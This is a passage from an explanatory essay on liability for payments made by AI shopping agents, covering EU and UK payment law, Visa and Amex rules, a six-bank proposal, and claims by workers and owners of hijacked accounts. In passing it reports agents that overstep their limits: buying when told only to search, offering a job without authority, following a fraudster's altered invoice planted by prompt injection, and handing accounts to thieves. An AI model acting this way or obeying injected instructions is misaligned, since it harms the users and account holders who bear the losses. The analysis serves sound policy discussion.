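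The UK regulations came from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which still applies in the EU in late 2026, so the same argument over consent arises there. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, and the customer normally bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive has no equivalent of Britain's general APP scheme. A replacement that EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 would add refunds for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but it won't apply before 2027. Those refunds would not cover a case where a fraudster deceived an agent by posing as an electricity company.

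Both systems also require strong customer authentication, which checks two independent proofs of identity. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that a customer might authenticate once when setting up the agent, or add sellers to a list of trusted payees. The second option gives banks a legal reason to offer payee lists, which would also have stopped payment of the altered invoice. The article found no specific UK guidance on who is liable when an agent gets a payment wrong.

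GoCardless, a British payment company, reports in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) that the Treasury plans to consult on legal liability for agents' transactions. If the government extended reimbursement for authorised push payment (APP) fraud to payments made by deceived agents, banks would have a direct reason to check new payees before releasing an agent's payment, but they might also refuse more legitimate payments.

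### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

Card networks can assign losses by contract before lawmakers act. According to Mondaq, Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on payments by agents. Visa requires an agent's provider to register with the network, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce spending controls that match them and keep records of each transaction.

These rules give providers a reason to build limits, because Visa can fine providers that break the rules. But they don't settle the user's $400 claim, and a provider that complies can still face a claim that its agent exceeded its authority. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, a post for the payment company Worldpay, Suresh concludes that who bears a disputed loss is still largely undecided under the Visa, Mastercard and American Express frameworks.

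American Express (Amex) has gone furthest towards answering that question for users. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover charges caused by an agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- the user has a US credit card issued by Amex
- the agent is registered with Amex and uses its developer tools
- Amex has received a record of the purchase that the user approved
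- the agent's purchase differs from that record
- the user has first tried to return the goods, where possible

Amex's cover would include the full price and other reasonable costs. The headphone purchase looks like a good claim because both the seller and the price went against the user's instructions. Amex may reject claims based on subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice". The cover also doesn't seem to protect a user whose agent believed a seller's lie and bought the more expensive shoes, if the price was within the approved budget.

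Musat (2026) reports in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* that Amex would also protect sellers from chargebacks for agents' errors. This apparently leaves Amex with the cost, at least initially. Amex would treat a payment by a compromised agent as fraud instead of error. That distinction could be hard to draw after a prompt injection, because nobody has broken into the agent.

Kiplinger describes Amex as the only credit card provider offering protection against agents' mistakes, but in its published terms Amex only promised to provide that protection in the future. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the system for recording users' instructions, published on 13 October, had no live integrations yet. Inc. Russia reports that Amex had seen no increase in disputes over agents' purchases. Amex can therefore promise cover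 without knowing what it will cost once such purchases are common.

If Amex's cover takes effect, it should encourage users and providers to record specific instructions, because claims based on vague ones may go unpaid. Amex would also have a reason to block payments that don't match the instructions, since it would otherwise have to refund them.

### What six banks asked for

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint warning about AI agents that shop. They called the current allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026) and complained that disputes don't involve every company responsible.

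Six global banks have proposed five principles for purchases made through AI agents, covering transparency, safety, privacy, choice and compatibility between systems. The banks want disclosure of an agent's involvement in each transaction, records of what the customer asked for, and dispute procedures that include all the companies involved. They also warn that an agent's provider might steer users towards payment methods that earn it higher commissions or offer users weaker protection. The principles are voluntary and have no deadline, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* says a further paper will explain how to apply them.

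The banks propose that losses should fall on the party where the risk or error entered. This seems fair, and it would suit the banks, because many errors enter before a payment reaches them. But it doesn't settle a case like the altered invoice, in which the fraudster wrote the instruction, the provider's model followed it, the owner gave the agent broad access, and the bank sent money to a new payee without asking for confirmation. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each failure, usually with no chance of recovering money from the fraudster.

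### Provider or user

The main argument for making the provider bear the loss is that it controls the agent. The provider chooses the model, tests it and decides when the agent must ask the user for approval. Each user sees only a few mistakes, but the provider can fix a fault for every user once it finds it. The provider can also spread the cost. If one purchase in 1,000 went wrong with an average loss of $80, an extra eight cents per purchase would cover the losses. Liability would also give the provider a reason to measure the agent's real error rate and reduce it.

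Users also have trouble proving what happened without the provider's records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after being told to find one but not buy it. The shop can show a valid order and the payment company a valid charge, but only the provider has the instruction. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but it wouldn't expressly require those records to connect the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment.

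One argument for charging the user is that they decided to delegate, chose the task and get the benefit. Only the user knows exactly what they wanted. If providers had to refund every disappointing purchase, some users would take less care with their instructions, and a dishonest user could have an agent overpay a friend and then claim the agent made a mistake. Providers might respond by asking users to confirm every purchase or by not letting agents make any.

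It can also be unclear who the provider is. One company may train the model, another may build the shopping agent, and a user may run open-source software on their own computer. A rule that always charged "the provider" would need to specify which company that is and cover cases where there isn't one.

Mondaq gives an example of how difficult ordinary cases could be. An agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never mentioned connection times but could reasonably argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. A court would have to consider what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that manages identifiers for organisations, argues that existing law can allocate such losses but that better proof of delegated authority is needed. Such proof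 would settle the headphones case but not the flight case, where the dispute is over how long the connection should have been.

Dividing losses according to recorded limits seems the most workable compromise. The provider would pay when its agent broke a limit the user had set, such as $100 at a named shop, and the user would pay for a permitted purchase that turned out badly. This would encourage users to set precise limits and providers to enforce them. It would also encourage providers to steer users towards loose limits, so the default settings would need scrutiny. Users would still bear the losses from small frauds within their limits, such as the $3 software licence.

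Confirmation prompts complicate the division of losses, because a click can shift the loss to the user even if it didn't prevent the error. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a log of their clicks would have looked like consent. A provider facing liability could add more prompts mainly to collect evidence of consent. Courts and card networks could discourage this by treating a click as consent only when the screen clearly showed the payee, the total and anything unusual about the payment.

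### Hired workers and stolen accounts

Payment rules can help a customer recover a fee, but they don't compensate a worker for an injury or unpaid work. The worker's claim depends on employment, contract and accident law, and the worker must also find someone to sue. That is fairly simple at Andon Market, where Andon Labs is the legal employer, but much harder on RentAHuman, where the customer may be anonymous.

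An agent's promise may bind its principal even if no person read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract without a human reviewing its actions. A principal could still argue that the agent lacked authority, just as Claudius had no authority to offer someone a job. Courts haven't been sympathetic to companies that disown their software altogether. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot gave a customer about a discounted fare. Neither the Act nor *Moffatt* settles who is responsible when an agent splits a harmful plan into innocent-looking errands, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

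If a thief takes over a shopping account and uses the stored card, the payment is probably unauthorised and the usual caps on the cardholder's liability apply. However, payment law does not cover the loss of a username, private messages or photographs. Owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts would have to rely on data-protection law, negligence or Meta's terms of service, though a judge dismissed the earlier claims based on those terms.

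A company that uses an AI agent for account recovery may not pay for most of the harm when the agent gives an account to a thief, although a regulator could still fine the company. The company saves on support costs, while account holders bear losses that are hard to price, such as lost photographs. A fixed payment for each wrongly transferred account would avoid disputes over what those losses are worth. It would also give the company a reason to delay risky account changes and keep human staff who can reverse them.
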